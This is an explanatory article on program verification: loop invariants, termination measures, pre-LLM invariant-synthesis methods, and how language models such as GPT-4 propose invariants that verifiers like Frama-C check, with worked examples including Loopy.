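# Language models that write loop invariants, ranking functions and proof annotations for program verifiers

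## What is a loop invariant, and why do program verifiers need one?

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every possible input. The specification usually gives a precondition (what the program may assume at the start) and a postcondition (what it must guarantee at the end). A program verifier automates most of the work by translating the program and specification into logical formulas and passing them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a given formula over integers, arrays and similar data. Verifiers can often handle code without loops with little help. Loops are harder because each one needs a loop invariant, a statement about the program's variables that holds when execution reaches the loop and after every iteration. Programmers have traditionally written invariants by hand, and researchers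 have worked for more than four decades on finding them automatically. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models to write them.

### Why running the loop is not enough

The following loop adapts an example from *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a system that uses language models to propose invariants for C programs.

```
x := 3
i := 0
while i < n do
    x := x + 7
    i := i + 1
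assert x ≠ 700
```

The input n can be any non-negative integer, so the number of iterations isn't known in advance. The integers are mathematical integers, with no largest value. The assertion is true because x takes the values 3, 10, 17 and so on, going from 696 to 703 and skipping 700.

Running the program with n = 5 and n = 1000 checks the assertion only for those two values. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, repeat the standard caution that testing can reveal bugs but cannot prove their absence. For example, tests could easily miss the bug that appears if the program's variables are 32-bit unsigned integers in C, which wrap round to 0 after 4,294,967,295. The assertion then fails only when n is 3,681,400,639.

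Unrolling covers more runs than testing. It replaces the loop with k copies of its body, each guarded by the loop condition, and gives the result to a solver, which checks every run of up to k iterations at once. It does not check iteration k + 1 or anything after it. In the original example, the argument that 100 copies are enough, because x has reached 703 by then and can only grow, depends on a claim about all later iterations. The unrolled program does not support that claim, so the argument relies on an invariant as well as unrolling.

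### Hoare's rule

Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced the standard way of making that kind of argument precise. It uses the Hoare triple, now written {P} S {Q}, which means that if P holds before the statement S runs, and S finishes, then Q holds afterwards. For an assignment, the verifier can calculate the triple by substitution. If a statement about x is to hold after x := x + 7, the same statement with x + 7 in place of x must hold before. For a sequence of assignments, the verifier repeats the substitution, working backwards from the postcondition. This does not work for a loop, because the number of substitutions is unknown.

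Hoare's rule of iteration avoids counting. Suppose that the loop body S preserves some statement I whenever it starts in a state where I and the loop condition B both hold. Then I still holds after any number of iterations, including none, and when the loop stops B must be false. So from {I ∧ B} S {I} it follows that {I} while B do S {I ∧ ¬B}. Hoare also has rules that allow a stronger precondition or a weaker postcondition, and with those folded in, the rule takes the form that Wei and colleagues use:

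$$\frac{P \Rightarrow I \qquad \{I \land B\}\ S\ \{I\} \qquad I \land \neg B \Rightarrow Q}{\{P\}\ \textbf{while}\ B\ \textbf{do}\ S\ \{Q\}}$$

In words, the conditions above the line are:

- **Entry:** whatever holds just before the loop implies I.
- **Preservation:** if I and the loop condition hold, one run of the body leaves I true.
- **Exit:** I, together with the failure of the loop condition, implies the property to be proved.

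Entry and preservation are the base case and inductive step of a proof by induction on the number of iterations. SMT solvers usually cannot carry out inductive proofs by themselves, according to the guide for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The soundness proof of Hoare's rule does the induction once for all loops, so the solver only has to check conditions on a single pass through the body.

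A statement that meets the entry and preservation conditions is *inductive*. An inductive invariant is *sufficient* if it also meets the exit condition for the property being verified.

### Candidates for the add-7 loop

A candidate that mentions only x must meet three simple arithmetic conditions: it must be true for x = 3, it must be true for x + 7 whenever it is true for an integer x, and it must be false for x = 700. The loop condition doesn't help here, because neither i < n nor i ≥ n restricts the value of x.

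| Candidate | Entry | Preservation | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | holds | holds | fails |
| x > 0 | holds | holds | fails: 700 is positive |
| x ≠ 700 | holds | fails: 693 leads to 700 | holds |
| x mod 7 = 3 | holds | holds | holds: 700 mod 7 = 0 |
| false | fails | holds | holds |

The rows for "true" and "false" mark the two ends of the scale. Verus' *Loops and invariants* uses the same pair to explain that an invariant can be too weak or too strong. The invariant "true" is always inductive but gives no information about the program's state, while "false" implies every property but doesn't hold on entry to the loop.

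The candidate x > 0 is not much more useful than "true". It is inductive, because 3 is positive and adding 7 keeps x positive, but it does not rule out x = 700. Wei and colleagues use it to illustrate that correct invariants are easy to produce, since any condition that always holds qualifies. A tool or language model can therefore produce many of them without getting closer to a proof.

A natural first candidate is the property itself, x ≠ 700. It is a true invariant, because no run ever has x equal to 700, but it is not inductive. The preservation check covers every state that satisfies the candidate and the loop condition, whether or not the program can reach that state. The value 693 satisfies both, and one more iteration gives 700. The pair (693, 700) is therefore a counterexample to the candidate. It is easy to misread as a bug in the program, but the program never reaches 693, and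 the candidate is just too weak to exclude it. If we add x ≠ 693, the check fails at 686 instead, then at 679, and so on through zero and the negative multiples of 7 without end. The proof needs one statement that rules out all of these values.

That statement is x mod 7 = 3. The starting value has remainder 3, adding 7 doesn't change the remainder, and 700 has remainder 0. The weaker x mod 7 ≠ 0 also passes all the checks, and so does x = 3 + 7i, which relates x to the loop counter. A loop can have several correct invariants, and which one is easiest to find or check depends on the tool.

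The checks also depend on how integers are defined. In the 32-bit version, 4,294,967,295 has remainder 3, and adding 7 wraps it to 6. Preservation correctly fails, because the assertion is false in that version. Hoare set out several treatments of overflow as alternative axioms and warned that a proof applies only to machines that satisfy the axiom it used.

Adding a fact that relates two variables often repairs an invariant that is true but not inductive. *ACSL 1.18*, the manual for the annotation language used by Frama-C, a set of analysis tools for C, has a loop that starts with x = 0 and y = 10 and, while y > 0, adds one to x and subtracts one from y. The annotation 0 ≤ x < 11 is true in every run but is not inductive, because it permits the state x = 10 and y = 5, from which the next iteration sets x to 11. Adding x + y = 10 makes the check succeed, because y > 0 then implies that x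 is below 10 before each iteration.

### Termination measures and intermediate assertions

Hoare's example divides x by y, both non-negative integers, by repeated subtraction. It sets r to x and q to 0, and while y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y × q. The loop ends when y ≤ r is false, which gives the other half of the result, that the remainder r is smaller than y.

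The proof has no precondition, so it covers y = 0, where the loop subtracts zero forever. The proof is still valid because a Hoare triple applies only to runs that finish. Hoare notes that his axioms give no basis for proving that a program terminates. To prove termination, the verifier needs a separate annotation called a termination measure, an expression that decreases with every iteration and cannot decrease forever. The division program can use r if y > 0, and the add-7 loop can use n − i. Theorists call these measures ranking functions and classify them by form.

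The languages of the three main deductive tools write the two annotations for the add-7 loop in nearly the same way. In Dafny, a programming language with a verifier built in:

```
while i < n
  invariant x % 7 == 3
  decreases n - i
```

In Verus:

```
while i < n
    invariant
        x % 7 == 3,
    decreases n - i,
```

In ACSL, which puts annotations in special comments so that a C compiler ignores them:

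```
/*@ loop invariant x % 7 == 3;
    loop variant n - i; */
while (i < n)
```

The Dafny version can use mathematical integers for x. Ordinary Rust and C code uses machine integers, so a complete proof in Verus or Frama-C would also need a bound on x that rules out overflow.

Programmers can often leave the measure out. According to Dafny's *Termination* page, the tool guesses B − A for any loop whose condition has the form A < B, which covers most counting loops. The same page also gives a much harder case, a loop that halves n when it is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 when it is odd, until n reaches 1. Whether this loop ends for every starting value is the Collatz conjecture, an open problem. For such cases Dafny accepts `decreases *`, which switches off the termination check.

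Then there are facts that are true, and that follow from what the verifier already has, but that the solver does not find. An intermediate assertion states such a fact at a point in the code; the verifier proves it there and uses it in later steps. Faria and colleagues give this example in Dafny, where `IsPerfectSquare` tests whether some integer squares to its argument:

```
var res := IsPerfectSquare(4);
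assert 2 * 2 == 4;
assert res;
```

To prove that *some* integer squares to 4, the solver has to find one, and the assertion in the middle line supplies 2. Sometimes the hint is a call to a lemma that the programmer has proved separately. For example, a loop in the Verus guide adds up the numbers from 1 to n. Before each addition, there is an assertion that the sum still fits in 32 bits, justified by a lemma call.

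Such hints are common, though they take up fewer lines than invariants and specifications. In a collection of 110 Dafny programs, Faria and colleagues counted 2,505 lines of ordinary code and 1,211 lines of annotation, 188 of which were hints. Without at least one hint, 56% of the programs would not verify. The need for a hint is hard to predict because it depends on the solver's heuristics, not on the program's logic. Developers tend to write the specification and invariants first, then add hints in response to error messages.

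### Verifiers that require annotations and verifiers that search for them

Dafny, Verus and Frama-C's WP plugin are deductive verifiers. They check an annotated program but, apart from simple guesses such as those for termination measures, rely on someone else to write the annotations. An example in the Dafny guide shows how little such a tool assumes about a loop. The loop counts i up from 0 while i < n, with the invariant 0 ≤ i, and the programmer asserts after the loop that i = n. The assertion is true, but Dafny rejects it because the invariant and the failed loop condition still allow i to be greater than n. Changing the invariant to 0 ≤ i < n doesn't work, because the final iteration breaks it, but 0 ≤ i ≤ n does. Verus assumes even less by default, because it verifies each loop separately from the surrounding function. The annotator must therefore repeat in the invariant any precondition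 the loop relies on.

A deductive verifier may therefore reject a program for several reasons. The program or its specification may be wrong, an invariant may be too weak or not inductive, or everything may be correct but the solver may need a hint. The error message helps to some extent. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dafny reports which proof obligation failed and where, and can produce concrete counterexamples for certain failures.

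Automatic verifiers, such as UAutomizer, CPAchecker and ESBMC, take a C program and a property and search for a proof themselves. They return a proof, a refutation or, often because time has run out, no verdict. When a proof needs an invariant, the tool has to construct it. UAutomizer's output includes the invariants it used, and Wei and colleagues collected these as training data for language models. The division between these tools and those that need invariants from the user is not perfectly clean. *Enhancing Automated Loop Invariant Generation for Complex Programs with Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists CPAchecker alongside Frama-C among the tools for which experts often have to derive invariants by hand.

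What counts as success for a language model depends on the type of verifier. With a deductive verifier, a person would usually have to write the annotations, so any annotation the verifier accepts from the model is a gain. An automatic verifier might have proved the property without help, so the model has to enable proofs that the verifier would miss or save more time than it takes to run.

### Finding an invariant and checking one

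No algorithm can produce a sufficient invariant for every loop that has one. An always-false assertion placed after a loop fails if and only if the loop ends, so a sufficient invariant exists exactly when the loop runs forever. If an algorithm could find every such invariant, we could decide whether any loop terminates by running the loop and the algorithm side by side until either the loop stopped or the algorithm produced an invariant. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all programs.

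Checking a proposed invariant involves one candidate and one pass through the loop body, whereas finding an invariant means searching through every statement that the logic can express. For the add-7 loop, checking means deciding whether some integer has remainder 3 when divided by 7 while the next value does not, and whether 700 has remainder 3. Solvers have complete methods for formulas of this type, which involve only addition, comparison and remainders by fixed numbers. An answer is no longer guaranteed when a formula multiplies variables together, as Hoare's division invariant does, or covers all elements of an array. The solver may then fail to verify a correct invariant, which is why intermediate assertions exist.

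Lecture notes from the University of Washington explain that a mechanical function enables the proof for code without loops, but for loops "you have to guess" both the invariant and the decreasing measure. The proof rule doesn't depend on where the guess comes from, so x mod 7 = 3 completes the proof whether a programmer, a search algorithm or a language model wrote it. A wrong guess wastes some solver time.

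## How did tools find invariants before language models?

Every earlier method restricts the search for an invariant in some way, and the restriction largely determines which loops the method can't handle. The add-7 loop from the previous section, which must not end with x = 700, is a good test case because several of the standard methods fail to find the fact its proof needs, even though that fact is short to write down.

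### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation runs a program on sets of states instead of single states. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the general theory in 1977. An analysis tool describes each set with a formula from a fixed family, called an abstract domain. It enlarges the set at the top of the loop until another pass through the body adds nothing new. The final set is an inductive invariant by construction.

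The simplest domain keeps one interval for each variable. In the add-7 loop, x starts in [3, 3], and the interval grows to [3, 10], then [3, 17]. Because n has no upper limit, the interval would grow forever. To prevent this, the tool uses *widening*, which sets a bound to infinity if it keeps moving. The tool ends with x ≥ 3 and i ≥ 0, which is true but doesn't exclude x = 700.

The domain of affine equalities, which Michael Karr introduced in 1976, works better here. The tool looks for linear equations that hold in every state. The states (x = 3, i = 0) and (x = 10, i = 1) lie on the line x = 3 + 7i, and so does every later state. This equation is one of the sufficient invariants from the previous section. The search needs no widening, because each enlargement raises the dimension of the set, which cannot exceed the number of variables.

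In 1978, Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs added polyhedra, which allow linear inequalities over any number of variables. For the add-7 loop, they give x = 3 + 7i and 0 ≤ i ≤ n, and therefore the exact final value, x = 3 + 7n. The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so many tools use less demanding domains such as octagons, which only allow constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c and so cannot express the coefficient 7 in 7i.

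All of these domains describe convex sets, which can't express "either this or that". Si, Dai and colleagues, in *Learning Loop Invariants for Program Verification*, give a small loop for which this matters:

```
x := -50
while x < 0 do
    x := x + y
    y := y + 1
assert y > 0
```

The invariant x < 0 ∨ y > 0 proves the assertion, but no conjunction of linear inequalities does. The loop can start at x = −50 with any integer y, however negative, and it can reach x = 10 with y = 61. Any convex set that contains all these states also contains states with x = 0 and y negative, where the loop stops and the assertion fails.

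### Solving for the coefficients of a template

A tool can also fix the shape of the invariant, leave its coefficients unknown and solve for them. Take the template ax + bi + c = 0 for the add-7 loop. The loop starts with x = 3 and i = 0, so 3a + c must be 0. Each iteration changes the left-hand side by 7a + b, so this must also be 0 for the equation to remain true. Setting a = 1 gives b = −7 and c = −3, and the invariant is x − 7i − 3 = 0, the same equation as before.

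This approach needs no widening or guessing of constants, but it can only find invariants that fit the template. If we leave out i and try ax + c = 0, preservation requires 7a = 0, and the only solution is the useless 0 = 0. Inequalities are also harder than equations. The tool has to find multipliers that show how the new inequality follows from the old one and the loop condition (Farkas' lemma guarantees that they exist for linear constraints over the rationals). These unknown multipliers multiply the unknown coefficients, which makes the problem nonlinear.

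### Interpolation and refinement

UAutomizer, one of the automatic verifiers from the previous section, starts by picking a path through the program that ends in a violated assertion. It then uses an SMT solver to check whether any input can follow that path. If one can, UAutomizer has found a bug. Otherwise, it tries to reuse the reason the path is impossible.

Suppose the path goes round the add-7 loop once and then fails. The first part of the path forces x = 10 and the second part requires x = 700, which is a contradiction. An *interpolant* is a formula that follows from the first part, contradicts the second and mentions only variables that appear in both. Here x = 10, x ≤ 10, x ≠ 700 and x mod 7 = 3 all qualify. UAutomizer builds an automaton that accepts every path the same argument refutes, removes those paths from the program and picks another path. If none are left, the program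 is correct.

How well this works depends on which interpolant the solver produces, since the definition of an interpolant does not require the formula to generalise. The formula x mod 7 = 3 is inductive, so a single argument covers every number of iterations. If the solver produces x = 10 instead, the tool has refuted only the path with one iteration. It must then refute the path with two, where the obvious interpolant is x = 17, and it can continue this way until it runs out of time.

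### IC3 and sequences of lemmas

IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011 for hardware circuits, builds an invariant from many small lemmas. It takes a state that violates the property, looks for states that can lead to it in one step, and tries to prove them unreachable. Each time it proves a state unreachable, it adds a lemma that excludes that state and, ideally, many similar ones.

A lemma doesn't have to be inductive by itself. It only has to be inductive relative to the earlier lemmas, a condition that Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LimICE*, write as

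$$\psi_1 \land \dots \land \psi_{j-1} \land \psi_j \land T \Rightarrow \psi_j'$$

where T describes one iteration and the prime marks the values after it. Each lemma must also hold on entry, and all of them together must imply the property. In the earlier ACSL example, the bound x < 11 is inductive relative to x + y = 10.

In the add-7 loop, IC3 would step back from 700 through the endless chain of multiples of 7 described in the previous section, but the lemma x > 0 stops the chain at 7. Only 0 leads to 7, and x > 0 excludes 0, so x ≠ 7 is inductive relative to x > 0. Then x ≠ 14 is inductive relative to x ≠ 7, and so on up to x ≠ 700, after a hundred such steps. This proof is valid, but the same approach would take a million steps for the assertion x ≠ 7,000,000. IC3 therefore depends on generalising from one excluded state to a whole class of them, which for this loop is the class of values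 that leave remainder 0 when divided by 7.

### Constrained Horn clauses

Tools for different programming languages end up looking for the same kind of unknown formula, so researchers have given the problem a common format. A constrained Horn clause is an implication in which some predicates are unknown. The add-7 loop, for n ≥ 0, becomes three clauses about an unknown predicate Inv:

```
x = 3 and i = 0                      implies  Inv(x, i, n)
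Inv(x, i, n) and i < n               implies  Inv(x + 7, i + 1, n)
Inv(x, i, n) and i >= n and x = 700  implies  false
```

These are the entry, preservation and exit conditions. A solver either finds a formula for Inv that satisfies all of them, which is an invariant, or derives "false" in finitely many steps, which shows that the program has a bug. A program with several loops or recursive functions has several unknown predicates, and the solver looks for them together. *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving* (Jiang, 2026) lists front ends for C, Java, Android, Rust and the smart-contract language Solidity, and solvers that include Spacer (a descendant of IC3), Eldarica and Golem. An improvement to one solver benefits all the front ends, though the format itself doesn't make any invariant easier to find.

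### Guessing from test runs

Daikon, which Michael Ernst and others developed around 2000, infers invariants from the values a program produces, not from its logic. It runs the program on test inputs, records the variables' values at chosen points and prints every property from a fixed list that held throughout. If the tests for the add-7 loop use values of n up to 50, the recorded values agree with x = 3 + 7i, but also with x ≤ 353, which fails at n = 51. A property Daikon prints is therefore only a candidate invariant until a verifier has checked it. For this reason, Wei and colleagues object to an early study that graded language models' invariants by comparing them with Daikon's.

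### Houdini

Houdini checks many candidate annotations at once. *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java* (Flanagan and Leino, 2000) presents it as a tool for a Java checker that relied on annotations programmers were reluctant to write. The algorithm assumes all the candidates, checks each one, deletes those that fail and repeats until a round deletes nothing.

Suppose we give Houdini five candidates for the add-7 loop: x > 0, x ≥ 3, x mod 7 = 3, x < 700 and "x is odd". All five hold on entry, where x is 3. In each round, Houdini assumes that every remaining candidate holds before one pass through the loop body and checks which ones hold afterwards.

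| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0 | kept | kept | kept |
| x ≥ 3 | kept | kept | kept |
| x mod 7 = 3 | kept | kept | kept |
| x < 700 | kept | deleted: 696 leads to 703 | |
| x is odd | deleted: 3 leads to 10 | | |

The first round deletes only "x is odd". The candidate x < 700 is also false, since x passes 700 whenever n is at least 100, but it survives this round because the check assumes the other candidates hold. The largest odd number below 700 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 is 689, and 689 + 7 is still below 700. The second round no longer assumes that x is odd, so x can start at 696. Adding 7 then gives 703, and the round deletes x < 700. The third round deletes nothing, and x mod 7 = 3 proves the assertion.

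Houdini always stops, because every round except the last deletes at least one candidate. If the solver decides every check correctly, the result is the largest inductive subset of the original candidates. In that case, Houdini never deletes a member of an inductive subset, because while all the members remain, each round's assumptions include them all, so they all hold after the loop body. There is only one largest subset because the conjunction of two inductive invariants is itself inductive, according to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo.

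Houdini can delete a candidate invariant that is always true. In an example from Imperial College London slides, a loop starts with x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3 and rotates the three values. The candidate x ≠ y always holds, but Houdini deletes it because the new x and y are the old y and z, and y ≠ z is not among the candidates. If y ≠ z and x ≠ z were also candidates, Houdini would keep all three.

Houdini only deletes candidates from the list, so its answer is always a conjunction of those that remain. It cannot change x < 700 to x < 800, or join two candidates with "or". For the loop that starts at x = −50, Houdini deletes the separate candidates x < 0 and y > 0, because the first fails during the loop and the second fails on entry. It keeps x < 0 ∨ y > 0 only if someone supplies the whole disjunction as one candidate.

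Flanagan and Leino generated candidates from simple patterns, such as comparisons of each integer field with earlier fields and with constants such as −1, 0 and 1. The candidates could include contradictory guesses like f < 0 and f ≥ 0, because the checker refuted at least one of them. On three programs of 500, 2,000 and 11,000 lines, warnings fell from 56 to 11, 252 to 41 and 1,250 to 545. The candidates were mostly annotations on methods and fields, not loop invariants. The Java checker also missed some errors by design, so fewer warnings meant less work for the programmer but did not prove the program correct. Flanagan and Leino noted that the result depends crucially on the initial list of candidates, and that too long a list slows the algorithm.

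### Learning from counterexamples

ICE learning can construct formulas that are not on a predefined list. Garg, Neider and colleagues, in *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*, describe it as an exchange between a teacher, which is a program verifier, and a learner, which sees the teacher's examples but not the program. The learner proposes a formula, and the teacher checks the three conditions. If the entry condition fails, the teacher returns a *positive* example, a state that the invariant must include. If the exit condition fails, it returns a *negative* example, a state that the invariant must exclude.

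When a candidate invariant fails preservation, the teacher cannot tell whether to label the counterexample positive or negative. Suppose the learner proposes x ≤ 50 for the add-7 loop. It holds on entry and excludes 700, but one iteration takes 50 to 57. The value 50 is unreachable, but the failed check doesn't show that. Labelling 50 as positive would rule out the correct invariant x mod 7 = 3, and labelling it as negative would rule out x mod 7 ≠ 0, which is also correct. So the teacher returns the pair (50, 57) as an *implication* example, which means that if the invariant includes 50, it must include 57. Earlier learners that used only positive and negative examples had to guess a label here, and a wrong guess could make a correct invariant impossible to find.

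Garg and colleagues learned invariants as decision trees. Each node of the tree compares an attribute, such as x or x + y, with a constant, and each leaf marks states as inside or outside the invariant. Each path to an "inside" leaf is a conjunction of comparisons, and the invariant is the disjunction of these paths, which Houdini cannot build. The algorithm chooses the comparison that best separates positive from negative examples, with a penalty for separating the two ends of an implication. Learning failed to converge even on simple programs when the algorithm ignored implications in choosing comparisons, but with the penalty it found invariants for all of the roughly 50 test programs.

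The attributes still limit what the tree can learn. Si and colleagues note that this system, ICE-DT, uses comparisons of the form x ± y ≤ c and so can't express x + y ≤ z. For the add-7 loop, a tree that only compares x with constants would have to memorise the run, using about a hundred separate intervals to include 3, 10, 17 and so on while excluding the multiples of 7 up to 700. Fan and colleagues describe a related problem on complex loops, where the accumulated counterexamples can constrain the learner so much that it slows down, generalises badly or finds nothing.

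### Neural networks before language models

Si and colleagues designed Code2Inv (2018) to learn from the program text, which ICE learners do not use. It turns the program into a graph whose edges represent syntax, control flow and links between uses of the same variable. One neural network summarises the graph, and another builds the invariant by adding one comparison, such as x < 4, at each step and joining it to the rest with "and" or "or".

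Code2Inv had no correct invariants to train on, so it used reinforcement learning, with the SMT solver Z3 checking its formulas. Because a formula would almost never pass every check, the system also gave partial rewards, based on which of the three conditions had failed and how many earlier counterexamples the new formula handled correctly. It learned a strategy for putting formulas together, and a network trained on some programs needed fewer attempts on new ones. Code2Inv found x < 0 ∨ y > 0 for the loop above after 26 calls to Z3. LoopInvGen, a conventional tool that learns from counterexamples and enumerates new features as it needs them, crashed on that loop after 1,119 calls.

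CLN2INV learns something much narrower, the numbers in a template. Ryan, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *CLN2INV*, run the program on random inputs, record the variables and fit formulas such as w₁t + w₂u = b to the records. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and "true" and "false" do not. CLN2INV therefore replaces each comparison with a degree of truth between 0 and 1:

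$$\mathcal{S}(t \ge u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-B(t-u+\epsilon)}}$$

The value is close to 1 when t is well above u and close to 0 when t is well below u, and a larger B makes the step sharper. The system can multiply the degrees of truth of two facts joined by "and". After training, it converts the weights back into an ordinary formula, and Z3 checks it. For a loop that starts with t = 10 and u = 0, then subtracts 1 from t and adds 2 to u until t is 0, the invariant to find is 2t + u = 20. *Learning Nonlinear Loop Invariants with Gated Continuous Logic Networks* (2020) extended the method to invariants with products and powers of variables.

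Code2Inv's benchmark had 133 problems, each a tiny program with a single loop over a few integer variables. Ryan and colleagues removed nine in which the property was false. CLN2INV solved all of the remaining 124, in 1.1 seconds on average, while Code2Inv solved 90. With training switched off, CLN2INV had only templates and constants from the program text but still solved 91, so most of the benchmark evidently needed no learning.

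The two evaluations also differ in their results for LoopInvGen, the conventional baseline. Si and colleagues reported that Code2Inv solved 106 problems, ICE-DT 100 and LoopInvGen 77. Ryan and colleagues, who allowed an hour per problem, reported 104 for LoopInvGen, more than for Code2Inv. Removing nine problems can't raise a score by 27, so the increase must come from the version of LoopInvGen or how the researchers ran it.

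### What conventional tools do well, and where they time out

For loops whose invariants are linear equations or bounds, conventional methods are fast and need no training data, and some are guaranteed to finish. Verifiers that combine several of these methods also handle far more of C than the neural systems did. SV-COMP 2026, the yearly competition of automatic verifiers, ran 61 C verifiers on 36,402 tasks (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*). The tasks include small loops, Linux device drivers and the BusyBox utilities, and the properties checked include memory safety, overflow and termination.

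Long loops with several phases are one persistent difficulty. Jiang gives an example in which a variable x grows by 2 in each of the first 500 iterations and then stays at 1,000 for the next 500. The assertion fails only after iteration 1,000, when the iteration counter reaches the value of x. A solver that reasons about one iteration at a time has to go through all 1,000 to find the bug. Jiang also collected 260 integer-arithmetic tasks that Spacer had failed to solve in 30 minutes. A tool that adds a language model settled 228 of them, finding a bug in 42 and a proof for 186, so in most of the settled cases Spacer had failed to find an invariant rather than a bug.

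Invariants are harder to find for nonlinear arithmetic than for linear arithmetic. Fan and colleagues tested six generators that use no language model, including ICE-DT, LoopInvGen, Code2Inv and CLN2INV, on 367 linear and 50 nonlinear problems. The margins they report imply that none of the six solved more than 263 of the linear problems (72%) or 20 of the nonlinear ones (40%). All six are research tools for generating invariants rather than complete verifiers like UAutomizer, so the figures don't measure what the strongest automatic verifiers can do.

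For arrays and linked structures, the solver sometimes can't decide whether an invariant about every element is inductive, so it has no concrete counterexample to return. *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* (Neider, Garg and colleagues, 2017) adapted counterexample-guided learning to this case by having the verifier return information about what it failed to prove. Even a successful proof can be hard to check independently. SV-COMP normally lets a verifier submit its invariants in a file for a second tool to validate, but in 2026 it did not support such files for assertions in its array, floating-point and heap categories.

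## How can an unreliable guess lead to a sound proof?

Abstract interpretation produces invariants that are correct by construction. Language models don't guarantee correctness, so the systems that use them guess and check. The model proposes an invariant, and a verifier or SMT solver tests the entry, preservation and exit conditions before accepting a proof.

### Why a wrong invariant cannot prove a false property

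If the assertion after the add-7 loop were x ≠ 703 instead of x ≠ 700, it would be false, because the run with n = 100 ends with x = 703. A model might still propose an invariant for it, but no proposal can pass all three checks. A candidate that passes the entry check must hold when x = 3, i = 0 and n = 100. If it also passes the preservation check, it must hold when x = 10 and i = 1, and so on up to x = 703 and i = 100. The loop stops in that state and the assertion is false there, so the candidate fails the exit check.

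The same argument applies to any run that violates an assertion, and it doesn't depend on where the candidate came from. Designers can therefore use unreliable methods to generate, filter, rank or repair candidates, as long as a sound verifier does the final check. If these methods don't produce a good candidate, a true property stays unproved.

The argument assumes that the program and specification stay the same. If a model edits the loop, weakens the assertion or adds a statement that the verifier accepts without proof, the verifier could prove something other than the original claim.

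### From matching Daikon to passing a verifier

In *Can Large Language Models Reason about Program Invariants?* (2023), Pei, Bieber and colleagues trained language models to predict the invariants that Daikon infers for Java programs. According to *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Generate Verifiable Specifications* (2024), the trained models were on a par with Daikon. This showed that a model can learn to reproduce Daikon's output from a program's text, without running it. But in *Can ChatGPT support software verification?* (2023), Jansen, Richter and Wehrheim point out that the evaluation didn't consider whether the invariants were valid or useful. A model could therefore get credit for a false prediction, such as x ≤ 353 for the add-7 loop.

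Jansen and colleagues used verifiers to check the invariants instead. They took 106 C programs from SV-COMP, each with one loop, a true assertion and a human-written invariant. They removed the invariant and asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for a replacement, up to five times per program. Frama-C validated at least one invariant for 75 programs, but many were too weak to help. With ChatGPT's invariants, Frama-C proved the assertion in 22 of the 75 programs, compared with 28 using the human ones. For the automatic verifier CPAchecker, 15 proofs depended on ChatGPT's invariants and 19 on the human ones.

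So ChatGPT could supply facts that a verifier needed. But Jansen and colleagues had restricted CPAchecker's own search for invariants to isolate the effect of ChatGPT's invariants, which left open whether ChatGPT could improve on the best automatic tools.

In 30 programs, ChatGPT copied a condition from a nearby assertion, and this accounted for half of the 22 useful invariants for Frama-C. A copied assertion normally passes the exit check automatically, so it works whenever it is inductive. The condition x ≠ 700 in the add-7 loop, for example, is not inductive.

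Frama-C also rejected some correct answers. In one program, y doubles each time x goes up by 1, and ChatGPT proposed `y == pow(2, x)`. Frama-C failed on a conversion between integers and floating-point numbers. When Jansen and colleagues gave ChatGPT this error, it replaced the power with a bit shift, `y == 1 << x`, which Frama-C accepted. The researchers judged 10 of the 31 candidates that Frama-C had not validated to be meaningful. In another program, Frama-C rejected k ≥ 0 by itself but accepted it together with other facts, so checking candidates one at a time can throw away useful ones.

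### Loopy: pooling, filtering and repairing answers

Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models*, built a system called Loopy that can use parts of several wrong answers. It works in four steps:

1. **Prompt.** Loopy gives the model a C program and asks for a list of invariants in ACSL. Frama-C checks each answer as a whole, and Loopy stops if one proves the assertion.
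2. **Pool.** If no answer works, Loopy puts the invariants from all the answers into one set.
3. **Filter.** Houdini deletes candidates from the set until the rest are jointly inductive, and Frama-C checks whether they prove the assertion.
4. **Repair.** If they don't, Loopy sends the annotated program and Frama-C's error messages back to the model. It checks the revised answer and, if necessary, runs Houdini on it.

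The repair prompt also specifies what kind of change the model should try. For example, if the loop preserves an invariant that fails on entry, the model should add a clause that makes it true there.

Houdini needs Frama-C to report correctly which candidates failed. If it blames the wrong one, Houdini may delete a fact that the proof needs.

Kamath and colleagues tested Loopy on 469 C programs, each with one loop, one function and only true assertions. They compared a short prompt that only asked for invariants with a long one that explained what an invariant is and gave general tips, such as stating upper and lower bounds for every variable. The table shows how many programs Loopy verified with GPT-4.

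| Method | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 15 answers, each checked as a whole | 237 | 293 |
| 15 answers, pooled and filtered with Houdini | 327 | 383 |
| 8 answers with Houdini, then up to 7 repairs | not reported | 398 |

With the long prompt, Houdini increased the number of verified programs by 90, and repair added another 15. GPT-4 had evidently written all the necessary facts for those 90 programs, but spread them over several answers or mixed them with wrong ones. Houdini also reduced the differences between models. With it, the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo verified 370 programs, only 13 fewer than GPT-4.

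Repair can do something that Houdini can't, as this example shows:

```
x := 1
while x <= 10 do
    y := 10 - x
    x := x + 1
assert y < 10
```

The variable y can have any value before the loop. GPT-4 first proposed five facts, including y < 10 and y = 10 − (x − 1), which hold after the first iteration but not on entry. Houdini can only delete them, but on the fourth repair attempt GPT-4 changed them to "x = 1 or y = 10 − x + 1" and "x = 1 or y < 10". Both hold on entry, because x is 1, and together they are inductive. When the loop ends, x is greater than 10, so y < 10 must hold.

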